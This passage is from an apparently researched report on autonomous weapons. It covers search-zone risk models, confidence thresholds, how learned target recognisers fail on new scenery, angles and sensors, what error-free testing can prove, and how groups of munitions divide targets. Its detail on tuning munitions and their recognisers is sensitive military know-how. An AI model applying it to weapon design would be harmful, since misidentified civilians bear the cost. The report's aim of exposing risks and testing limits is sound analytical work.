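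The ceiling stays low only while the targets remain in the zone. If nine-tenths of them withdraw or are already wrecks, it rises to about 36%, even if the weapon never mistakes a wreck for a working target. A zone that was justifiable on the first day of an offensive could be a bad one on the third, even with the same weapon and orders.

### What the confidence threshold can do

In the model, a stricter confidence threshold lowers both r and p, so the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more real targets. Engineers describe this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of real targets a system accepts against the share of false targets it accepts. Kish and colleagues use a curve adapted from research on medical diagnostic tests and assume a fairly capable sensor.

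In the researchers' main example, the zone contains 25 false targets on average. With the fixed threshold that gives the best chance of attacking the real target, the weapon recognises that target 72% of the time. It attacks the real target in 53.5% of sweeps and a false one in 31.8%. When the researchers cap wrong attacks at 20%, recognition falls to 56%, but the weapon still attacks the real target in 48.3% of sweeps. The cap therefore reduces wrong attacks by almost 12 percentage points and successful ones by about 5, while sweeps that end with no attack rise from about 15% to 32%. The cap seems worthwhile unless the target is so urgent that a failed search would be a disaster, though a different curve would give different numbers.

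Making the threshold looser than the 72% setting is a mistake even for a commander who cares only about hitting the real target. The weapon is more likely to recognise the target if it gets there, but it is also more likely to be used up on a false target on the way. Such loose settings are worse for both military effectiveness and the protection of civilians, and these two aims conflict only when the threshold is stricter than the 72% setting.

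Kish and colleagues also considered varying the threshold during the flight. For a target that could be anywhere in the zone, the best schedule improved the chance of attacking it by at most 3.4% over a fixed setting. Without a cap on wrong attacks, that schedule loosens toward the end of the flight until the weapon would accept any object it meets, which they call a "go for broke" tactic. This happens because the calculation gives an unused munition no value, so there is no benefit in saving it as the flight ends. The result illustrates the risk of optimising a weapon for successful attacks alone.

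Rosario finds that a tight cap flattens the schedule, and that varying the threshold then has almost no benefit. A military that imposes a tight cap could therefore require a fixed threshold and lose little. Testers would then examine one setting instead of a schedule.

Some demands can't be met at any threshold. In a hypothetical case by Kish, a commander wants a better than 50% chance of attacking a target and a less than 30% chance of attacking any false target. The analysts find this impossible with their weapon and give the commander a chart of the odds with looser caps on false attacks and more warheads. The chart doesn't include the options of searching a smaller zone or not launching. Kish also finds that extra warheads add little when the cap is tight.

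The value of a smaller zone is clearest in another of his examples. People know the target's position to within a standard deviation of half a kilometre, there are five false targets per square kilometre, and the weapon spirals outward to a radius of five kilometres. With a fixed threshold, the weapon can keep wrong attacks to 20% only if the threshold is so strict that it attacks the real target less than 6% of the time. Varying the threshold helps a great deal, but mainly because the best schedule switches the sensor off early, which in effect shrinks the zone.

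If people shrank the zone themselves to a radius of one kilometre and used a fixed threshold at which the weapon recognises the target 70% of the time, the same formulas would give a 54% chance of attacking the real target and a 19% chance of a wrong attack. The threshold is a poor substitute for a boundary that fits what people know about the target's position.

### Where the assumptions fail

The Air Force researchers checked their formulas in several ways. Jacques compared versions of them with a simple simulation and found differences of less than 6%. Rosario reports that a colleague's more detailed simulation also agreed closely, and that another colleague built a physical test with a remote-controlled car that used a camera to search for coloured shapes of different sizes. These checks support the algebra but are weak evidence about a real district, because the experimenters decided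 how to scatter the objects.

Civilian objects are spread unevenly, and vehicles gather in car parks, at markets and along roads. Suppose a weapon is sent to search 20-square-kilometre zones that contain no real target, and each zone has on average 0.1 objects that the weapon would mistake for one. If these objects are spread evenly across the zones, the chance of a wrong attack is about 10% in each. If they are all in the one zone in ten that contains a town, the average chance falls to about 6%, but the chance in that zone is 63%. A commander who relied on the average would greatly underestimate the risk of sending the weapon there. Military vehicles use roads and towns too, so a real target may well be among the clustered civilian objects.

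The model can accommodate known clusters of false targets. Kish divides his commander's search area into parts with different densities, and the best threshold is stricter where false targets are dense. The formula for an empty zone still works if rA is replaced by the expected number of accepted false targets along the weapon's path. Extra ground with false targets on it still adds risk, but area alone is a poor way to compare zones. Five square kilometres of a town where r is 0.2 carry the same risk as 200 square kilometres where r is 0.005.

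Movement causes a different problem. Kish assumes that real and false targets stay still, and acknowledges that later work will have to deal with moving ones. When a weapon circles over a road junction, the risk of a wrong attack depends far more on the traffic than on the size of the zone. If the junction holds ten vehicles at any moment and the weapon would wrongly accept 0.1% of vehicles as targets, a count at one moment gives a 1% chance of a wrong attack. But if 600 vehicles pass through in an hour and no real target appears, the chance over the hour is about 45%. A small zone is therefore safe only if the search is short or little traffic enters. This is a good reason to limit area and time separately, even though the basic model combines them.

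A circling weapon also looks at the same parked lorry more than once, though the model includes only one look. The looks aren't independent, because whatever made the lorry resemble a target the first time is probably still there. Jacques illustrates this with two weapons that meet the same object, which belongs to one of three types. Each weapon accepts these types as targets 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, with an average of 10% over the whole mix. If the first weapon accepts the object, it is more likely to be one of the confusing types, so the chance that the second also accepts it rises to 14.5%. If the first rejects it, the second's chance of accepting it falls only to 9.5%.

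If a weapon has a 10% risk of attacking a false target on its first look, the same arithmetic suggests that a second look after a rejection would bring the total risk to almost 19%. The true figure could be lower, because the same software may give the same answer whenever it sees the same view. If it always does, the second look adds no risk, but it also adds no protection when people use it to check the first.

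The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows r exactly before launch. Kish and colleagues write that planners can get all the relevant numbers from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle (the make-up and location of its forces). An order of battle might list decoys, but it won't list tractors, delivery vans or families fleeing in lorries. r also depends on the chance that the weapon accepts a false target, which is estimated from tests that may not resemble the place where people use it.

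An error in r has the same effect as an error in the size of the zone. If the true rate is 0.05 instead of 0.005, a 20-square-kilometre search carries the risk that the table gives for 200 square kilometres, which is 39% instead of 5%. Jacques uses both rates in his examples and recommends testing how much the results change as the rate varies. Rosario advises planners who are unsure of the density of false targets to overestimate it, so that wrong attacks stay below the cap even if the threshold is stricter than necessary. This is sensible, but it works only if their estimate exceeds the true density.

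So a commander can't use the percentages in the table to judge how dangerous a particular search will be. Comparing two searches is more reliable. If the same weapon looks for the same kind of target over similar ground, halving the number of objects it examines roughly halves the chance of a wrong attack, provided that chance is small. This holds whether the weapon's true error rate is high or low, so people can reduce the risk by shrinking the search zone even when they can't measure the risk.

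## How learned target recognition goes wrong

Developers can estimate how often a weapon accepts a false target only by testing it, and learned target recognition that tests well in one place may do worse in another. In one radar experiment, accuracy fell from about 97% to 23% when the scenery changed but the types of vehicle stayed the same.

### How a recogniser is trained

Developers label each image or other sensor recording in a collection with the type of object it contains. The model, usually a neural network, turns an image into a score for each object type. Training software compares these scores with the label and adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the correct type would score higher. It repeats this many times over the whole collection.

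Developers then test the model on labelled images that they held back. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common practice of splitting one collection at random into training and test sets. The test can show whether the model has merely memorised its examples, but not how well it works in other conditions, because both sets come from the same places, sensors and days. Two radar images of a vehicle from nearly the same direction may also be almost identical, so a random split can leave a near-copy of a test image in the training set.

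Engineers can choose each entry in a signature library like the Harpy's, but nobody could write down every way a tank can look from every side and in every light. Training avoids that work because the model learns useful patterns from labelled examples. But it can learn any pattern that helps separate the labels, including the grass on which one type of vehicle happened to be parked.

Neither method can tell when a civilian bus is carrying soldiers, because both recognise only an object's type. MSTAR, a set of radar images from the 1990s that researchers still use as a standard test, covers ten types of military vehicle. One of them, the D7, is a bulldozer, and another, the ZIL-131, is a lorry that civilians also drive.

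### What the score means

A score of 90% for "tank" means a 90% probability that the object is a tank only if about 90% of the objects with that score really are tanks. Engineers call a model with this property calibrated, but it can lose the property when the mix of objects changes.

Suppose developers calibrated a model on images of vehicles, half of them tanks. A score of 90% means a tank is nine times as likely as another vehicle to get that score. In a district where only one vehicle in 100 is a tank, the odds that a vehicle with that score is a tank are 9 to 99, so only about 8% of such vehicles would be tanks. This happens even if every vehicle looks the same as it did in training. A confidence threshold of 90% would let most of those false targets through.

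### New scenery

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path, and it works at night and through cloud. Modern networks correctly identify about 99% of the vehicles in the MSTAR dataset. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested where that accuracy comes from by blanking out a central square 96 pixels wide in each 128-pixel-wide image, which removed the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, when guessing would give 10%.

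Researchers have warned since 2004 that the background in MSTAR images can give away which vehicle is shown. The vehicle alone is also enough to do well on the test, and a network that saw nothing else scored 98.5%. Nothing in the training favours relying on the vehicle over the background, though only the vehicle would still be a useful clue in other places.

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a newer collection, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on the two open scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it in a city, a factory and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes. When Shaya removed the background from both the training and the test images, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. Learning the old background had therefore caused some of the network's errors, but most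 of the loss in accuracy remained. Part of that remaining loss probably occurred because buildings and trees can hide a vehicle from radar or add reflections of their own.

Training on more radar images didn't solve the problem. SARATR-X, a model first trained on about 180,000 of them, scored 16.8% in the new scenes. When the vehicles were deleted from the images, it was better than the ordinary network at guessing from the background which vehicle had been there.

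### New angles, sensors and weather

*ATRNet-STAR* also compares ten recognition methods under several kinds of change. The table gives the best result in each test.

| What differs between training and test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing deliberate (random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation, the orientation of the radio waves | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, how steeply the radar looks down | 43.1% |
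| Kind of scene | 33.6% |
| Azimuth, which side of the vehicle the radar sees | 29.0% |

The best scores in the table overstate the performance to expect from any one method, because different methods scored best in different rows and a weapon's developers have to choose one in advance. The method that scored 96.4% on the random split scored only 19.5% in new scenes.

In other ways, the table may understate how well a weapon would perform. It counts confusing two makes of small car as a full error, and a weapon that only has to tell tanks from cars might do much better. But the test may also have been easier than real use, because the vehicles stood well apart and the researchers left out car parks, where civilian vehicles cluster.

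Shaya measured the effect of the depression angle more closely, using the same number of training images each time. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. This could matter for a weapon that dives at its target, because its view steepens as it approaches. Unless developers have trained the model for these steeper views, it may identify the target less reliably at the end of the dive than at the start.

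Detectors that use thermal cameras show similar losses. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a vehicle detector on three sets of thermal images from drones. They measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with missed vehicles, false alarms and badly placed outlines. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the same three sets, 50.8 on a similar set from elsewhere, and 25.6 on a set from a drone flying much lower.

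Some of that decline is because the low-altitude set is harder. Even after the researchers added real images from it to the training data, the detector scored only 52.3. Unfamiliarity therefore lowered the score by about 27 points on this set and about 17 on the similar one.

A learned detector can perform worse when the camera changes. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) examines detectors that look for small drones. A detector trained on images from one camera system scored 0.459 on images from another, compared with 0.690 for a detector trained on images from that second system.

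Weather should strongly affect thermal recognition, because a vehicle's heat pattern depends on its engine and on the conditions it has been standing in. Measurements that isolate the effect of weather are hard to find. *ATRNet-STAR* used radar images collected without rain or snow, and mostly at night. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used footage with both rain and snow, but all its aerial footage came from France and all its ground-level footage from Norway, so the effects of weather and viewpoint cannot be separated.

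Their study does show that general-purpose detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar military footage. The best reached an average precision of about 30%. On a stricter version of the measure, none exceeded 10% for small objects seen from the air. Some of the errors are harmless, such as an outline that leaves out a tank's barrel. But the detectors only had to label objects as "vehicle" or "person", with tanks and family cars in the same class, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a detector could tell a tank from a family car.

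None of these figures comes from a fielded weapon, and armies may have better models and more relevant training images. The size of the drop is more informative than the absolute score. The drop also occurs with radar and thermal sensors, and with several kinds of network, so it probably isn't specific to one design.

### Objects that are not on the list

Many recognisers turn their scores into percentages that must add up to 100. If the list of target types contains only a tank, a howitzer and a radar lorry, and the sensor detects a combine harvester, the model might give the tank 85%, the howitzer 10% and the radar lorry 5%. This means only that the harvester resembles a tank more than the other two. Other designs score each type separately and can reject them all, but an unfamiliar object can still score highly if it shares enough features with a familiar one.

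Shaya tested a related problem, in which the training images cover some vehicles better than others. The network was trained on images of 30 types of vehicle at depression angles of 15 and 60 degrees, and of another ten types only at 15 degrees. When tested at 60 degrees, it identified the ten types correctly in 9.0% of images and mistook them for one of the other 30 in 89.5%. Random guessing would have made that mistake 75% of the time. When the training images included none of the 40 types at 60 degrees, the network identified the ten correctly more often, in 22.4% of images. Shaya attributes this to the network having learned to treat the steep view as a clue that the vehicle was one of the 30.

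The network identified the 30 well-covered types correctly 68.6% of the time, so a test of only those types would have made it look fairly competent. A military image collection could easily have the same imbalance, with many aerial images of enemy armour and few of local farm machinery. The model might then be more likely to label a civilian vehicle as military when viewing it from above, because so many of its training images showed military vehicles from that angle.

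A misidentification is more dangerous when the model gives it a high score. Training usually keeps rewarding a higher score for the correct label even when that label already has the highest score, which can push scores close to 100%. The model may then give equally extreme scores to images it gets wrong. Shaya describes the mistaken identifications as confident but doesn't report their scores, so it isn't clear how many of them a strict threshold would have stopped.

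### Camouflage and deception

Camouflage changes the features that a recogniser uses. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 images of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. For seven of those types, it scored 86.6 mAP on similar images and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the 303 camouflaged test images were close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was still easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another.

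That error may be less serious for targeting than it sounds, because the test images showed only military vehicles. If the detector confuses one enemy tank with another, both are still military targets, although confusing an enemy tank with a friendly one could be fatal. The test doesn't measure how often the detector would mistake a tractor under a tarpaulin for a howitzer.

A decoy presents features that the recogniser accepts as a target's. It need not convince a person, since the model may have learned to rely on features a person would ignore. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists stability under jamming and deliberately misleading inputs among the basic requirements for radar recognition. Random tests can't establish that stability, because an opponent looks for the cases in which the model fails.

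Deception can also endanger civilians indirectly. If an army starts moving its soldiers in ordinary vans, its enemy may widen the target profile to include vans. The weapon will then recognise more of the army's vehicles, but it will also accept far more civilian ones as targets.

### What the remedies achieve

The most effective remedy in these studies is to train on the conditions the weapon will meet. When Eker and colleagues added real thermal images from the new areas to the training data, the detector's score rose from 50.8 to 67.5 on the similar set and from 25.6 to 52.3 on the low-altitude set. They also tried artificial thermal images generated from colour photographs of the same areas. The best mixtures of these with greyscale photographs gave roughly 60–70% of the improvement from real thermal images.

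Someone still has to photograph the area beforehand, which may be impossible behind enemy lines. Military image collections are also often small and secret, and *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) notes that public sources add little variety.

Stein and colleagues used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to their training images, which raised the score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9. Drawing plain black bars over the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden objects. The edited images helped with two kinds of camouflage. For a third, which the software imitated badly, the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, but results varied enough between training runs that the drop may be due to chance.

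Another approach is to reject an object if the patterns its image produces inside the model differ too much from those produced in training. This might catch the combine harvester. It would also reject many camouflaged tanks, and it would accept a civilian lorry that closely resembled a military one. Shaya's results suggest that if the model's internal patterns partly reflect the background, an unknown vehicle in a familiar field may also be accepted.

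Calibration corrects a model's scores but doesn't change its identifications. In a common method, developers use labelled images to find a single number that makes the scores less extreme, then apply it to every image. The types stay in the same order, so the model makes the same mistakes, but the user can set a more meaningful threshold. The correction is reliable only in conditions like those in the labelled images. Shaya's network was right about 97% of the time in its training scenes, so calibrating it there would bring its average score to about 97%. If its scores stayed that high in the new scenes, they would overstate its accuracy by 74 percentage points.

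Combining sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a radar and a thermal camera each wrongly accept 1% of civilian lorries as targets, and the weapon attacks only what both accept. If the errors are unrelated, the weapon accepts one lorry in 10,000. If half the lorries that fool the camera also fool the radar, perhaps because of their shape, it accepts one in 200. Requiring both sensors to agree also makes the weapon miss more real targets. If each sensor recognises 90% of tanks and their misses are unrelated, the weapon will recognise only 81%.

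The last remedy is to abstain from identifying a target when the evidence is weak. Shaya proposes checking whether the library has images from close to the current angle and sending the case to an analyst if it doesn't. Shaya hasn't tested this rule, and its effect depends on which vehicle types the software checks. If it checks only the type that the network has named, it will usually find no gap, because the network mistakes poorly covered vehicles for well-covered ones. If it checks every type in the library, a gap in any one of them would send every image from that angle to the analyst.

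The rule also wouldn't detect unfamiliar scenery or a vehicle missing from the library. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon can't reach an analyst and can only hold back its attack.

### What a test without errors can establish

Suppose a model wrongly accepts a share p of the civilian vehicles it examines as targets. The chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, this is about 5%, so the model would fail a test that allows no errors about 95% of the time. A worse model would fail more often.

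If a model makes no errors in 3,000 trials, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after error-free testing is 3 divided by the number of trials. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without an error. At the busy road junction described earlier, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 meant a 45% chance of a wrong attack within an hour.

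The trials must also be independent, and consecutive video frames of the same lorry aren't. Liezenga and colleagues' test set has 3,316 frames from only 80 videos. If a model made no errors on it and every frame counted as a separate trial, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 1 in 1,100. If all the frames in a video succeed or fail together, there are only 80 trials and the limit is about 1 in 27. The actual limit is presumably between these two figures.

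Results from independent trials apply only to conditions like those tested. Ten kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather and six viewing angles make 300 combinations, so 3,000 trials divided equally allow ten for each. Ten trials without an error rule out, at 95% confidence, only an error rate above about 26% for that combination, so a model could pass the whole test and still be dangerous in snowy woodland.

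*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how much accuracy can vary with conditions. It tested a general-purpose image classifier, without special training, on 289 images of military vehicles from three Ukrainian videos. The classifier was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, a drop that testing on only the first two would not have revealed.

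The researchers also tried to find such weak spots automatically, with software that groups test images by their surroundings and describes each group in words. The software could pick out disturbances deliberately added to photographs of dogs. With military images, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers don't consider the method ready to replace human inspection. Even a better version could only sort images testers had already collected.

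### Learning after fielding

Learning after a weapon's release changes the model's parameters, as a software update does, so earlier test results no longer apply. The new model may be better, but 3,000 successful trials of the old model don't establish an upper limit on the new model's error rate.

Further training can improve a detector's performance in one setting and damage it in another. When Liezenga and colleagues trained a detector further on civilian drone images, its average precision rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial military footage but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on ground-level footage. Testing only on aerial footage would have missed the loss. The researchers retrained the detector in a laboratory, where they could measure the loss, but a weapon that learned during a mission could suffer the same loss without anyone noticing.

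A detector can be trained on new images without getting much worse on the old ones. When Eker and colleagues mixed new images with old ones, their detector's score on the original sets barely changed. But they had verified labels for both. A weapon in the field usually has nobody to confirm its classifications, so it would have to train on its own labels. If it classifies a farm lorry as a launcher and trains on that label, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

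An enemy could also use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort the data a weapon learns from. Ayeza Areej, a researcher at a security institute in Islamabad, warns of this in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*.

Freezing the model means that its test results still apply to the version in use, but the world continues to change. New military uniforms, for example, can make an old model less accurate (Colijn and Podar). A frozen model therefore needs an expiry date or regular checks against recent images. Developers can update it at a base, test the new version on both old and new conditions, and release it only if it passes. Updating the model this way is slower than letting it learn in the field, and people could die because of the delay when an enemy changes its equipment quickly, but it ensures that each new version is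 tested before use.

### Could machines identify targets better than people?

The best argument for machine recognition doesn't require it to be perfect, because people make serious mistakes too. A munition doesn't need to protect itself, so its users can set a stricter threshold for attacking than a frightened soldier might apply. A recogniser can also use radar and thermal data that people find hard to interpret. The best model in *ATRNet-STAR* told 40 types of vehicle apart with 96% accuracy in familiar conditions, which most people probably couldn't do from radar images.

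Machines are also easier to test and correct than people. Developers can put a frozen model through 300,000 identical trials overnight if they have the images, which nobody could do with an exhausted gunner. When they find an error, they can correct it in every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its crews one by one. If such a model made fewer wrong identifications than people in the same situation, insisting on human recognition would lead to more civilian deaths. This argument is strong and could well be right for some combinations of target, sensor and terrain.

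The vehicle studies above compare models with other models, so they can't show whether a recogniser does better than trained operators. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and the same is true of praise. A fair test would give a particular recogniser and trained operators the same objects, sensor data and time to answer. It would take place somewhere the developers hadn't seen, with decoys and realistic numbers of civilian vehicles. The testers would compare false alarms at the same rate of correct identifications, since either side could avoid false alarms by identifying almost nothing as a target.

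Operators would also need their usual sources of information, such as radio reports or the sight of children near a vehicle. Removing these would simplify the comparison but make it unfair, because a person can use them to notice that a correctly identified lorry is evacuating a village. The test should also include people working with the same software, since the two together might do better than either alone.

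Such a test would have to be large. Suppose people wrongly accept 2% of civilian vehicles as targets and the machine accepts 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 2,300 independent civilian vehicles for the people and another 2,300 for the machine. They would need similar numbers for each kind of terrain the claim was meant to cover.

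## When several weapons choose targets at once

Several weapons can attack the same target even if they all recognise targets correctly. Suppose ten weapons each independently pick one of ten equal targets at random. The chance that none of them picks a given target is 0.9^10, or about 35%. On average, they attack about 6.5 different targets, including 2.6 that are each attacked by two or more weapons, and leave 3.5 alone. Adding weapons is an inefficient remedy, since twenty would still leave about 1.2 targets untouched on average.

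Real weapons could choose the same target more often than weapons that pick at random. Ten copies of the same software, with the same view and the same priority rule, would all rank the same target first. Weapons that start from different places and each attack the nearest target would spread out more.

A second attack on the same target can be useful if the first fails. If each attack has a 50% chance of destroying its target, ten weapons assigned to ten different targets destroy five on average, while ten that each pick one of those targets at random destroy four. Duplication then reduces the number destroyed by a fifth, compared with over a third if every attack succeeds. But a second attack on a false target has no such benefit, and it may hit people who have come to help the victims of the first.

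### Dividing the targets

The simplest solution is for people to assign each weapon its own target before launch. The weapons then need no radio link to avoid each other's targets, so jamming doesn't lead two of them to attack the same one. But if one weapon crashes, the others can't take over its target without a link.

People can instead divide a search zone into sub-areas, one for each weapon. If the weapons navigate accurately, no two of them can attack the same parked vehicle, though a moving vehicle may cross a boundary and come within reach of a second weapon. The division can be inefficient, because one sub-area may contain four targets while the next contains none. With a communication link, weapons can help in neighbouring sub-areas. Without one, each sub-area depends on its own weapon and goes unsearched if that weapon crashes, but the boundaries still apply.

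A weapon can also announce by radio which object it has selected, so that the others leave that object alone. They have to work out whether an object they see is the announced one, which is hard if several similar vehicles are close together or moving. If the message doesn't arrive, two weapons may attack the same vehicle, and without any radio link, every weapon is again choosing independently. If the weapon that made the announcement is shot down, the others may keep avoiding a target that no weapon will attack.

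A central allocator is a single computer that collects all the reports and gives each weapon a task. It can divide the work better than weapons that each know only part of the situation. However, *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (Gillen, 2001) points out that the whole group then depends on one station, which becomes a more valuable target. If the station or its link fails, all the weapons lose their instructions at once.

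People have to decide beforehand what the weapons will do if communication with them fails. The weapons could complete their last task, hold their attacks, or start selecting targets individually. The last option preserves the most military value, but it gives the weapons more discretion just when people have lost contact with them.

### Early simulations of cooperation

The US Air Force Institute of Technology, which developed the single-weapon search model described earlier, also simulated groups of weapons. In Gillen's simulation, eight weapons searched about 300 square kilometres for 20 minutes. The area contained eight real targets, two non-targets and scattered clutter. When a weapon classified an object as a target, it reported the object's position to the others, which then decided whether to leave their search paths and attack it too.

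Gillen tuned the decision rule separately for four scenarios and ran each 200 times. Joint attack changed the number of different targets destroyed by −0.7% to +4.1%. The largest gain, from 2.70 to 2.81 targets, came when warheads were weak, so a second hit was often useful, and targets were clustered, so a diverted weapon might find another nearby. Gillen reports overall improvements of about 5–7%, but those averages include measures that count repeat hits on targets already destroyed.

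Even these small gains didn't carry over reliably to other scenarios. A rule tuned for one scenario usually improved overall results by only 0–2% in another, and sometimes made them worse. As the rate of attacks on false targets rose, joint attack offered no advantage and often reduced performance, because one weapon's mistake could draw others away from their search.

Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, compared three arrangements, again with eight weapons. In the first, the weapons didn't communicate, and each could attack only what it had found itself. In the second, any weapon could attack a target that another had reported. The third also required a further look at an object, by the same weapon or another, before any weapon could attack it. The table gives the average number of real targets destroyed, followed by the average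 number of wrong attacks.

| Wrong-attack rate per km² | No cooperation | Joint attack | Joint attack with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 / 0 | 1.93 / 0 | 1.89 / 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.79 / 1.28 | 1.49 / 0.88 | 1.76 / 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.65 / 2.35 | 1.32 / 1.65 | 1.85 / 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 1.39 / 3.72 | 0 / 0 | 1.78 / 0.41 |

At every rate, joint attack alone destroyed fewer targets than no cooperation. Dunkel attributes this mainly to too many weapons attacking the same few targets. Even without communicating, two weapons could often find the same target, because neighbouring search strips overlapped by half. The last row has zeros because Dunkel tuned the rules to destroy more targets and make fewer wrong attacks, and at the highest rate the best rule for joint attack was never to attack anything.

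Confirmation takes time away from searching, so it slightly reduced the number of real targets destroyed when there were few false targets. Above about 0.005 false targets per square kilometre, weapons using confirmation destroyed more real targets than those using the other arrangements, because fewer weapons were used up on wrong attacks. At 0.005, confirmation cut wrong attacks from 1.28 to 0.15 and barely changed the number of real targets destroyed, so a commander who also wants to avoid wrong attacks should prefer it there too.

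These results come from Dunkel's second attempt. In the first, cooperation did no better than independent search at destroying targets, and with more lethal warheads it did worse. Dunkel concluded that the decision rule and the tuning goals were at fault, changed both, and repeated a limited set of scenarios with a warhead that destroys its target half the time. The changes were reasonable, but results that appeared only after them need an independent check.

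Gozaydin's *Analysis of Cooperative Behavior for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (2003) reports that cooperation significantly reduced both wrong attacks and the number of targets destroyed. Schulz nevertheless cites Gozaydin's work, along with Dunkel's, as evidence that confirmation makes a group more efficient. Both can be right if the weapons not wasted on wrong attacks are worth more than the lost kills. Schulz also cautions that confirmation can't eliminate misidentification and that it makes the group miss more real targets.

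Both simulations assumed favorable conditions. In Dunkel's, all the objects stood still and every message arrived. In Gillen's, reports of targets could fail at long range, but a weapon's announcement of its own attack always reached the whole group. Neither simulation therefore tests what happens when two weapons fail to receive each other's claims to a target.

### What recent trials add

Armies and companies now fly groups of drones, but the published trials provide little evidence about these problems. Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, reports eight weeks of army experiments with a group of eight aircraft, and presents the group as useful for tasks such as surveillance. Mediafax's *Noul război* describes a British, American and Australian trial in which up to six drones at a time scanned designated areas while software coordinated them. These trials support the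 idea that a group can divide up an area, but they can't show how often it would attack the wrong target unless the aircraft also select targets.

The American company Auterion held a live-fire demonstration in Florida in which three drones under one operator destroyed three separate targets, according to *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese news report. The operator had designated the targets, and the software handled navigation, formation flying, collision avoidance and the final approach. Three drones that each picked one of three targets independently at random would all pick different ones 22% of the time, so one success with three drones is weak evidence of how well a larger group would divide up its targets.

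By contrast, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish test in which a single drone chose and struck a target using a map drawn by people. The two demonstrations tested coordination and target selection separately, so their success doesn't establish that a group can do both at once.

There is also little evidence about what happens when weapons lose their connection. Mediafax repeats a statement by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin that a defensive formation of drones kept working when some of them briefly lost theirs. A formation can survive a short gap if each drone stays on course. But a drone that misses another's claim on a target can attack the same target within seconds, and restoring the connection afterwards doesn't undo the second attack.

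### Confirmation by an identical weapon

Dunkel's simulation treated every look at an object as an independent random draw, so one weapon's mistake did not make a second weapon more likely to repeat it. Errors are unlikely to be that independent when two weapons have the same sensor and trained model. If one mistakes a combine harvester for a missile launcher, the other probably will too.

Suppose each weapon accepts a false target with chance p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that both weapons always accept the same false targets. The chance that both accept a given false target is p² + ρp(1 − p). If each accepts 5% of false targets, the results are:

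| Correlation between errors | Both weapons accept a false target | Second weapon confirms the first one's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If two weapons make independent errors, requiring the second to confirm the first one's target makes accepting a false target twenty times less likely. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second weapon confirms more than half of the first one's mistakes, so confirmation only roughly halves the risk. Even a correlation of 0.1 lets through almost three times as many false targets as independent errors would.

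The weapons in Dunkel's simulation accepted 20% of the false targets they examined. Two independent checks of a false target would both be wrong 4% of the time, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong 12% of the time. The large drop in wrong attacks in the simulation would therefore probably be much smaller for identical weapons that share a model.

Requiring a second weapon to confirm each target rejects fewer real targets when the two weapons' misses are correlated. If each weapon recognises 90% of real targets and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both will recognise 85.5% of them, compared with 81% for the two independent sensors in the earlier example. A group of identical weapons may therefore seem to work well in a test that counts mainly real targets, but because the second weapon rarely disagrees with the first, its agreement is weaker evidence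 that a target is real.

Using a different kind of sensor, or a model trained on different images, should make the second weapon's classification more independent of the first's. Viewing the target from another side may also help if, for example, a harvester resembles a launcher only from the front. None of these measures guarantees independence, because both models can lack training examples of the same local vehicle. Testers can measure the correlation between the weapons' errors by showing both the same false targets and counting how often both accept one. If a developer claims a joint error rate below 0.25%, testers would need about 1,200 independent false targets to support the claim with 95% confidence, even if the weapons made no joint errors.

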